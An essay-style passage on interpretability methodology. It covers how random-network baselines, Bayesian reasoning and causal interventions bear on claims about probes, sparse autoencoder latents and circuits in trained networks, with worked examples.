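| Structure claimed | Example | Does an untrained network have it? | What a match does to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The activation at "Paris" identifies the word | Yes | Supports it |
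| Architectural | Activations reveal a token's position even without positional embeddings | Yes | Supports it |
| Learned | Training gave the layers a map of the world | No | Removes the score as evidence |
| Used | The network uses the map to answer questions about distance | No | Removes the score as evidence |

If the random network keeps the trained embeddings, a match counts only against claims about the layers.

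Heap and colleagues raise a subtler doubt about this premise. One could say that a random transformer does perform a basic computation, preserving or amplifying the sparse structure of its input, and that SAEs describe it correctly. On this view, a latent for "vegetables" in a random network is a correct finding, and the only mistake would be to say that the network learned it.

### What would the trained network have scored otherwise?

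Even for claims about learning, a random network can be a poor baseline. The score is evidence of the structure if the trained network would probably have scored lower without it. A random network is used to estimate what that score would have been, but it also differs from the trained network in many other ways, because training changes more than the structure in question.

Training can discard information that a probe could otherwise use. Translation training, for example, made it much harder for a probe to identify which words a sentence contained. Suppose an untrained network scores 90% on a syntax task because its activations reveal the neighbouring words. A trained network that had discarded this information and learned no syntax might score only 75%. If the real trained network has also discarded it but scores 90%, that is good evidence that it learned something about syntax, even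 though it only matches the untrained network.

Comparing a trained network with a random one can also lead researchers to overestimate the structure they are testing for. For example, a trained network can beat a random one on a syntax task partly because it has learned what words mean.

Parra draws a related distinction, calling random-weight models a "matched reference" rather than a permutation null. Comparing a trained model with them tests whether training adds anything to what the architecture, tokenizer and fitted readout already provide. A permutation null would instead give the score expected when activations and brain responses are unrelated. Neither baseline is a trained network that lacks only one structure. The closest substitutes in the experiments so far are probably the networks Patil and colleagues trained on other equations.

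### How far a score should move a belief

The argument treats evidence as all or nothing, but Bayes' theorem gives a degree. Suppose an SAE's latents are either learned features or simple single-token latents, and a researcher thinks a given latent is equally likely to be either. Suppose also that 90% of learned features and 85% of single-token latents score above some threshold. (These numbers are made up.) If the latent passes, the probability that it is a learned feature is

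(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.85) = 0.45 / 0.875 ≈ 0.51

The test result raises the researcher's probability from 50% to about 51%. The increase is small because it depends on the ratio between the two pass rates, and 90% is only 1.06 times the pass rate for single-token latents. If 20% of single-token latents passed, the same result would have raised the probability to 82%.

The researcher would learn more from a failure. Only 10% of learned features fail the test, compared with 15% of single-token latents, so a failure lowers the probability to 40%. Passing a test can therefore give a claim almost no support, even though failing it would count somewhat against the claim.

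Repeating a weak test raises confidence slowly. A latent would need about 39 independent passes to reach a 90% probability of being a learned feature, and runs of the same test on the same latent aren't independent. A different kind of test helps far more. Suppose the second test checks whether a latent responds to a word in some contexts but not in others, and that 40% of learned features pass it but only 4% of single-token latents do. If the latent passes this test too, and the two tests are independent within each group, the probability that it is a learned feature rises from 51% to 91%.

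### Why matching averages don't refute a particular feature

The calculation also shows why a match between two SAEs' average scores doesn't rule out any one latent as a learned feature. The match makes the score uninformative, so the researcher is left at about 51% rather than at zero. The averages could match even if every latent in the trained network were a learned feature and every latent in the random network responded to a single token, as long as both kinds were equally easy to describe.

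Researchers often have other evidence for the latents they write about. When Bricken and colleagues removed the contribution of their Arabic-script latent, the network got worse at predicting Arabic script. A latent in a random network could hardly pass this test, because such a network can't predict Arabic script to begin with. The average fuzzing score on a random network, however high, does not weaken that result.

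### The view that SAEs describe the data

One explanation for the matching scores is that SAEs describe the data more than the network. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues this in detail and distinguishes features of the activations, which account for statistical patterns in them, from features of the model, which the network uses in its calculations. Activations are functions of the input, so they contain many patterns from the data that the network doesn't use. For example, a network might treat two input numbers as unrelated even though they always fall on a complicated curve when plotted against each other. Someone who studied the network's activations would still find the curve.

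An SAE can also divide up information differently from the network. Suppose a layer represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents could have one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active at a time, or one for each combination, with only one active at a time. Training favours fewer active latents, so the SAE would learn combinations such as "red square", which the later layers never use as a unit.

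Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, gives a similar example of a network that draws animals. Its early layers turn a request for a giraffe into 50 numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its later layers draw whatever those numbers describe. An SAE on the later layers would probably find latents for giraffes and elephants. But the drawing procedure uses only the numbers, and given the right ones it could draw a unicorn even if its training data contained none.

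The random-network results fit this view, since an SAE could find patterns in the text whatever the network's weights. But the latents don't reflect only the text. SAEs trained on the same text find different latents in trained and random networks, and the ones from trained networks depend more on context. The post's central concern doesn't depend on random networks, though. The animal-drawing network is trained, and its "giraffe" latent could score above any random baseline without being a unit that the network computes with.

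A good reply to Bushnaq is that language models handle a huge number of subjects but only a few at once. An SAE has too few latents to use one for every combination within every subject, so it may have to learn the network's own, more reusable features. That seems plausible, but it doesn't show whether a particular latent is one of those features.

Another reply is that combined latents are still useful, because adding up the effects of "red square" and "red circle" shows what red does. This is true, but the researcher has to look at what later layers do with the latents to know which ones to group. This supports the post's main point that activations from a single layer aren't enough.

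### The view that the metrics are at fault

Both Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. interpret their own results more narrowly, as evidence against the metrics. Korznikov et al. call their findings "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs".

The best evidence for this view is that other measures do separate trained networks from random ones. An SAE on the trained chess network reconstructed the board much better than one on a random network, which couldn't have happened if SAEs found nothing that training had created. Chanin's control with shuffled decoder directions left probing and interpretability scores unchanged, which shows directly that some metrics are flawed.

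But the metrics are probably not the only problem. Researchers choose between SAE designs partly by these scores, so flawed scores can lead to flawed SAEs. Also, in Korznikov and colleagues' test with artificial features, which didn't rely on the doubtful metrics, most kinds of SAE still missed nearly all the features. That is evidence against those SAEs, at least on data of that type.

### The view that too many explanations fit

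*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls getting rid of random-network artefacts "a low bar". Two explanations can both beat every random network and still contradict each other. The paper shows this with a network small enough to check every candidate circuit. The network's input X is 0 or 1, two units copy it (A = X and B = X), and the output is A OR B. A candidate circuit keeps some of the units and sets the others to 0.

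| | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | Output when X = 0 and someone sets A to 1 | Output when X = 0 and someone sets B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits reproduce the network's normal behaviour perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, which no preference for simplicity can break because the two units are interchangeable. Setting individual units to 1 settles the question, because only the circuit with both units then agrees with the network every time. A comparison with random networks wouldn't have helped, because none of the three circuits matched the behaviour by chance.

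SAEs have a similar problem. In *Methodological disaster zone*, notes on a comic song about interpretability methods, Christopher Potts (2026) points out that an SAE's latents aren't unique even if it reconstructs activations perfectly at a fixed level of sparsity. For example, the usual sparsity penalty is the same whether a concept is represented by one latent at strength 4 or by two latents at strength 2.

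For probes and SAEs, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests restricting the kinds of explanation allowed. For circuits, it suggests more targeted interventions, such as setting A to 1. If several explanations still fit, researchers should report all of them. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the explanations.

This seems the most serious of the three views for anyone who wants to find a network's actual mechanism. Better metrics could fix the problem Heap and colleagues found, but even a perfectly accurate metric would give the same score to explanations that fit equally well.

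### Other responses

The current version of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* discusses five alternatives to its own position:

- **Better methods will solve the problem without new statistics.** The paper replies that many of the improvements so far, such as limiting a probe's capacity or adding random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time.
- **A network implements one particular algorithm, and the aim is to find it.** The paper accepts that this may be true, but someone who believes it still needs evidence that rules out the other candidates.
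- **Simplicity and similar virtues can decide between explanations.** They can help, but the tie between A and B shows that they don't always decide.
- **Explanations are descriptive statistics of a function.** This works for claims about what a network does on ordinary inputs. A claim that a component carries out a certain step is also about what would happen if someone changed it.
- **Explanations should be judged by their usefulness.** The paper is sympathetic, but warns that a test of usefulness can give false positives if it has no baseline.

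The argument from usefulness is the most persuasive of these, because it can make the origin of a structure irrelevant. Someone who only wants to find texts about dentistry has no reason to care whether a probe relies on learned or inherited structure. A random baseline is still useful here because it shows whether a system that needs much less computation would find the same texts.

The paper doesn't apply its framework to exploratory work or to studies of what people understand from an explanation. The exception for exploration is reasonable, since researchers looking through latents for ideas don't need a null model until they present one of those ideas as a finding.

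### Beating a random network doesn't prove use

The opposite mistake is to assume that a network must use anything that training put there. A network with two hidden units shows why this doesn't follow:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(−x)

output = h₁ + h₂ = |x|

The difference h₁ − h₂ equals x, so a linear probe can recover x perfectly, including its sign. In a random network of this size, both units have weights of the same sign half the time, and then no probe can recover x for half of the inputs. The probe therefore does better on the trained network on average. But the trained network's output depends only on the sum h₁ + h₂, so the sign of x is a by-product of how the network computes |x|. Adding 1 to h₁ and subtracting 1 from h₂ changes the probe's reading by 2 without changing the output.

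Real networks also learn things they don't need. Researchers once had high hopes for neurons in image classifiers that respond to a single class of object, according to Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. Later experiments showed that these neurons harm the network's performance, and further work traced them to an early stage of training. Although these neurons were learned and easy to interpret, studying them was a poor way to find out how a good classifier works.

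A claim that a network uses some information should also name the output it is used for, because a network can use information for one output and ignore it for another. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, study features that seem redundant for predicting the next token, and measure how much each feature's influence on later tokens contributed to its development. If researchers intervene on such a feature and check only the effect on the next token, they could miss what the feature is for.

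In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) compared what probes could read with what the network needed. They trained small transformers on nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket has to match the most recent one still open. Probes could read how many brackets were open (the depth) and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting. But removing the directions for depth didn't lower accuracy on harder versions of the task, and removing a few directions for distance had almost no effect.

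Removing the same number of random directions did substantial damage, so the test was sensitive enough to detect an effect. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection. However, further interventions suggested that the network's attention mechanism uses depth and distance to select which positions to attend to.

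The same gap appears in larger models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a word's category was often readable from the activations of Qwen3 14B, but that changing the relevant directions had little effect on the model's word predictions. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) finds that speech sounds are readable from the top layers of a model tuned to recognise speakers, although they account for a negligible share of the variation in those layers. This shows that a probe's accuracy reveals little about what a layer mostly represents, though the model may still use the speech sounds.

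### A claim about a probe

Suppose a researcher claims that a language model's middle layers learn whether a sentence's subject is plural, and that the model uses this to choose between "is" and "are". Each claim needs its own comparison.

To test the claim about learning, the researcher should fit the same probe with the same labels to the embeddings alone and to re-randomised networks that keep the trained embeddings. The probe has to perform better on the trained network's middle layers than on either of these baselines, as in the place-name experiment.

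To establish the claim about use, the researcher has to shift the activation from singular to plural along the probe's direction and check whether "are" becomes more likely. The control is a shuffled-label direction like Eftekharizadeh's that changes the activation by the same amount. Comparisons with random networks cannot replace this test, however many networks are used.

### A claim about an SAE feature

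A researcher might read through 1,000 latents, pick the most convincing one, and claim that it represents legal language. Because the researcher chose this latent for being exceptional, it is fairer to compare it with the best latent from a random network than with the average score. This means training an SAE with equally suitable settings on a re-randomised network and picking the most convincing of 1,000 latents. Ideally, whoever picks and rates the latents shouldn't know which network they came from. Some latents in Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs had quite abstract descriptions, so the best random latent may be more convincing than one would guess.

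The comparison should also be between latents of the same kind. A latent that is active on many legal terms may have a lower fuzzing score than one that is active only on "vegetables", but the lower score is not evidence against it. If the random SAE has no latents that respond to such a varied set of related words, that is better evidence of learning than any difference in average scores.

To show that the network uses the latent, the researcher can remove its contribution and compare the effect with that of removing other latents in the same SAE whose contributions are equally large. Removing the latent should worsen predictions of legal text more than removing the others does, but it shouldn't have a larger effect on predictions of other text.

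### A claim about a circuit

A circuit is most naturally compared with other circuits in the same trained network. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a transformer with 16 attention heads that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced by high-energy collisions. The paper identifies a circuit of six heads, which had an AUROC of 0.953 with all the other heads switched off. The average for 200 random sets of six heads was 0.869, and eight of those sets did at least as well as the circuit.

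The Monte Carlo formula gives p = (1 + 8)/(200 + 1), or about 0.045, so the circuit is better than a typical set of heads. But it is far from unique. If 4% of the 8,008 possible sets of six heads from 16 do as well, there are about 320 such circuits. The result is also less impressive if the search for the circuit favoured sets of heads with high scores. Someone who tried 25 random sets would have a 64% chance of finding one at least as good.

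To test whether training built the circuit, the researcher would also have to run the whole search on untrained networks.

The paper also reports that some heads collect information, others relay it, and others read it out. It prefers the circuit partly for this reason, since random sets of heads don't generally have such a clear interpretation. But neither a high score for the whole set nor damage from removing one head establishes these roles. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. The sudden change also disturbs other regions, so its effect doesn't isolate what the silenced region does. In transformers, later parts of the network can partly make up for a missing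 head, so removing a head can understate its role.

A claim about roles therefore needs a more specific prediction. If a head relays the collecting heads' output, replacing the collecting heads' activations with those from a different jet should change both the relay's output and the final classification. Restoring only the relay's original output should then bring back much of the original classification. The researcher can repeat the procedure with heads outside the proposed chain, where restoring the output should make much less difference.
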